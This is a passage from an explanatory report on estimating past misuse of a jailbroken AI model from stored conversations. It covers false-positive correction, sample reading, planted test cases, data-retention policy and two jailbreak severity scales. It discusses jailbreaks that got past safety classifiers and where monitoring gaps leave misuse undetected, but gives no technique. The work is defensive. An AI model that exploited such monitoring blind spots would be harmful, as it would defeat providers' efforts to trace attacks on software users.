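Suppose Anthropic stored 50 million conversations with Fable 5 before the shutdown (the figures here are invented). It has an AI model read them all and flag those in which someone seems to be using the technique to attack software. The model flags 60,000, or 0.12%.

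The 60,000 flags include false alarms and leave out the cases the search missed. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the search would flag about 50,000 of the 50 million conversations even if nobody had misused the technique, so about 10,000 of the flags would be real cases. If the detection power is 80%, those 10,000 would be four-fifths of the real cases, for a total of about 12,500.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. The exact formula is:

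true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection power − false-positive rate)

With these figures, the estimated share of real cases is (0.12% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.025% of 50 million conversations. The formula also subtracts the false-positive rate in the denominator because each real case leaves one fewer harmless conversation for the search to flag by mistake. When misuse is rare, this second subtraction barely changes the answer.

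The false-positive rate matters far more in the upper half. If the rate is 0.12% instead of 0.1%, false alarms account for every flag and the estimate falls to zero.

| False-positive rate | Estimated cases if detection power is 80% | Estimated cases if detection power is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 43,800 | 87,600 |
| 0.10% | 12,500 | 25,100 |
| 0.11% | 6,300 | 12,500 |
| 0.12% | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 0.13%, the formula gives a negative number of cases, so the investigator would know that the assumed rate was too high for these conversations.

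Measuring the rate this precisely takes a large sample of conversations known to be harmless. If the investigator ran the search on 10,000 of them, it would flag about 10 at a rate of 0.10% and about 12 at a rate of 0.12%, a difference that chance alone could easily cause. With a million, it would flag about 1,000 at the lower rate and 1,200 at the higher. Chance typically moves such counts by only 30 or so, so the investigator could tell the two rates apart.

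Even a precisely measured false-positive rate may be wrong for the conversations under investigation. Suppose the search wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations about code and almost no others. If 10% of conversations are about code, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%. A new model known for being good at programming may attract more programmers. If 12% of its conversations are about code, the rate rises to 0.12%. An investigator who had measured the rate on an older model would report 12,500 cases of misuse when there were none.

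### Reading a sample and planting tests

Staff can read a random sample of the flagged conversations, so that the investigator doesn't have to rely on the false-positive rate. If they read 600 of the 60,000 and judge 100 to be real, that implies about 10,000 real cases among all the flags, give or take roughly 1,800. Dividing by the detection power of 80% gives 12,500 again. Reading 600 conversations at five minutes each would take 50 hours.

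If the staff found no real cases in the 600, the rule of three would put the share of flags that are real below 0.5%. That is at most 300 real cases among the 60,000 flags, and about 375 in all. For an investigator who suspects that most flags are false alarms, this would be much stronger evidence than the formula can provide.

The readers make mistakes too. If nobody had misused the technique and the readers wrongly judged 5% of harmless conversations to be malicious, they would report about 30 cases in the sample, which scales up to 3,750 cases that never happened. Two people could read each conversation separately, and frequent disagreement would suggest that they can't reliably tell attackers from defenders. With a request as ordinary as Amazon's, they would probably disagree often.

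Reading flagged conversations doesn't measure how many cases the search missed. Finding the missed cases by reading unflagged conversations would take enormous effort because they would be so rare, and it might break the provider's privacy rules. For organizations whose conversations it had not previously stored, Anthropic promised that employees could read a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

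Planting test conversations solves this problem. If staff planted 200 conversations that use the reported technique for a clearly malicious purpose and the search flagged 160, its detection power would be about 80%, with a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Planting harmless conversations, such as a volunteer repairing an open-source program, would also show how often the search wrongly flags innocent people. The investigator has to remove the planted conversations before counting the cases.

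Anthropic may already have had some realistic test material. If Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on the public service after its release, their sessions were among the stored conversations, and a search that missed them would be of little use. But a search designed around those sessions would find them easily, so the planted conversations should come from people who have not seen Amazon's report.

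The result is a number of conversations, and one criminal could be responsible for hundreds of the 12,500. To estimate the number of attackers, the investigator should also count accounts, allowing for stolen ones.

### Thirty days of storage against a promise to store nothing

All of this depends on stored conversations. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those of organizations with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider discards a conversation after processing it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the new rule overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying on older models. Nothing changed for people with consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

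Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, each step of an espionage campaign may look innocent. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic also defended the rule as a way to research jailbreaks and limit their effects.

The 30-day retention period was long enough in this case. Conversations from June 9 would have remained until July 9, more than a week after Anthropic published its account of the jailbreak. Anthropic also had time to set aside relevant data, which its rules let it keep longer for a safety investigation. Thirty days would have been too short for a jailbreak that stayed unpublished as long as Barton-Cooper's.

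Customers had good reasons to object. A bank's prompts may contain details of a merger, and a hospital's may contain patients' records. Stored data can leak, courts can demand it, and the provider's staff may read it. Anthropic limited staff access to a small group of approved reviewers, who could not copy or download conversations, and recorded every access in a log the reviewers could not alter. These measures do not help customers whose contracts or regulators forbid outside companies from keeping the data.

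The retention rule also had a commercial cost. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called it "a big unforced error" because OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. A provider that stores conversations for safety may lose customers to one that does not, and then nobody can search those customers' conversations.

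Anthropic changed its policy around the launch of Fable 5.1, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to the customers' own internal applications of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and allows Anthropic to withdraw it. The classifiers that check incoming requests still apply to everyone, and other customers remain under the 30-day rule.

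A retrospective search can't cover conversations with zero retention. Suppose that 20% of conversations have zero retention and that misuse is spread evenly across customers. A search that detects 80% of the misuse in the other conversations would then detect 64% of all misuse. The loss may be smaller, because a bank that passes Anthropic's checks is less likely to be a front for criminals than an anonymous account. But it would be larger if thieves looked for stolen keys belonging to customers with no stored records, as the proxy programs that resold Amazon Bedrock access did.

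Customer-controlled storage keeps the evidence but divides it among customers. When the automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads the content, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. After a new jailbreak report, Anthropic might have to ask each customer to search its own records or approve a search of them. Some would do this well and others not at all, much like the customers who held the email records of possible EchoLeak attacks. A customer is also well placed to notice an intruder using its account, since it knows what its staff work on, but the attacker could be one of the people who receive the alerts.

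To store less, a provider could delete the text after 30 days but keep the date, account and classifier score for a year. Those records would help trace an account that later turned out to be criminal, but they would not help find a technique like Amazon's, because it had got past the classifier that produced the scores.

### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

The June dispute was partly a dispute about words, since Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four measures:

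- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total is the minimum rating. Anthropic can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be possible for a long time. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples, which range from a publicly shared prompt that removes safeguards for many kinds of attack, at CJS-4, to a textbook database attack found in common tutorials, at CJS-0.

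The scale would not have settled the argument over Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic believes that the technique gave attackers nothing new, which means a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0 whatever the other scores. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos-level abilities would have scored the capability gain high. But both sides would at least have known that they disagreed about capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe smaller disputes of the same kind. Although Gleave's organization has contacts at many developers, it finds that labs contest the severity of its reports and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

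The discoverability score depends on an assumption about other people finding the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's technique seems to have fit both descriptions before June 12, because it was easy enough for many programmers to stumble on and the people who reported it had not published it.

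Scoring a confidential technique at zero makes sense if the reporter is the only person who has it. The reporter's silence keeps criminals from copying the technique from the reporter, which matters because few criminals invent their own methods, but it doesn't affect anyone who found the technique independently. In the earlier invented example of 50 teams, the chance that someone else had found it would still be 64% if the reporter promised secrecy. That chance also grows while the developer works on a fix, but the score stays at zero.

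The problem would mostly disappear if one score measured how widely known a technique is and another measured how easily others could find it. An unpublished technique that took a specialist team months would score low on both. An easy technique known only to one discreet researcher would score low on the first but high on the second, which would give the developer a reason to search its records promptly.

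In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its own scale as Version 1.0. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The fourth, how easily others could find and reproduce the technique, is worded closer to what one needs to estimate prior exploitation, because a reporter keeping a technique quiet does not make it harder for others to discover. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, so the scoring may change.

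Neither scale has a score for actual use, so a jailbreak that criminals have exploited for months could get the same rating as one that only the reporter has tried. Anthropic came closer to counting use in its June 30 post, where its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic could also use its discretion to raise the rating of an exploited jailbreak, although it does not list exploitation as a reason to do so.

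There is a case for rating a jailbreak without considering whether anyone has used it. A developer has to rate a report within hours or days, usually before anyone has searched for misuse, so an early "none known" could lower the rating only because nobody had looked. Ratings would also be harder to compare between companies if they depended on how well each one searches its records.

But a developer deciding whether to shut down a model needs to know whether a jailbreak has been used as well as how much harm it could do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's scale to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The current version of CVSS rates the flaw itself and has a second, optional measure for whether attackers are known to have used it. A jailbreak scale could do the same, with separate entries for "not searched" and "searched, nothing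 found", plus the dates and detection power of the search. Amazon's jailbreak would have begun as "not searched", and Anthropic would have had until July 9, when the first conversations expired, to change that entry.
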